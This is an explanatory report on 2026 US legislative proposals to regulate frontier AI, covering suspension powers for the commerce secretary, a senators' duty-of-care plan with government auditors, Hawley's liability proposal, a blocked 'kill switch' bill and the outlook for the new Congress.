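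WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would gain the power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, and the summer's events support that. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but few people would have called it an imminent catastrophe, so this power would probably not have applied.

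Senators were negotiating a different approach in September, a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They included John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would not pay the auditors, which would remove one conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit people with the necessary skills. Reuters' sources were an aide and a lobbyist, and the plan could have changed since.

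Republican Senator Josh Hawley prefers to hold AI companies accountable through lawsuits. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he proposed making companies liable when they design agents recklessly, and that he rejected both an antitrust exemption for developers and any role for them in drafting the rules. Liability wouldn't require regulators to understand every model, but it compensates victims only after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

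None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought parts of his wider AI package might reach a floor vote in December. Simpler bills had also stalled. In September Senator John Kennedy tried to use unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models, and Rand Paul blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried about the effect on ordinary products such as medical software. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

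The new Congress will probably be more willing to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain because Trump will still be president. He has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Thune's part in the September talks suggests they might find them. To override a veto, they would need about eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, which looks much harder unless another incident changes Republican minds.
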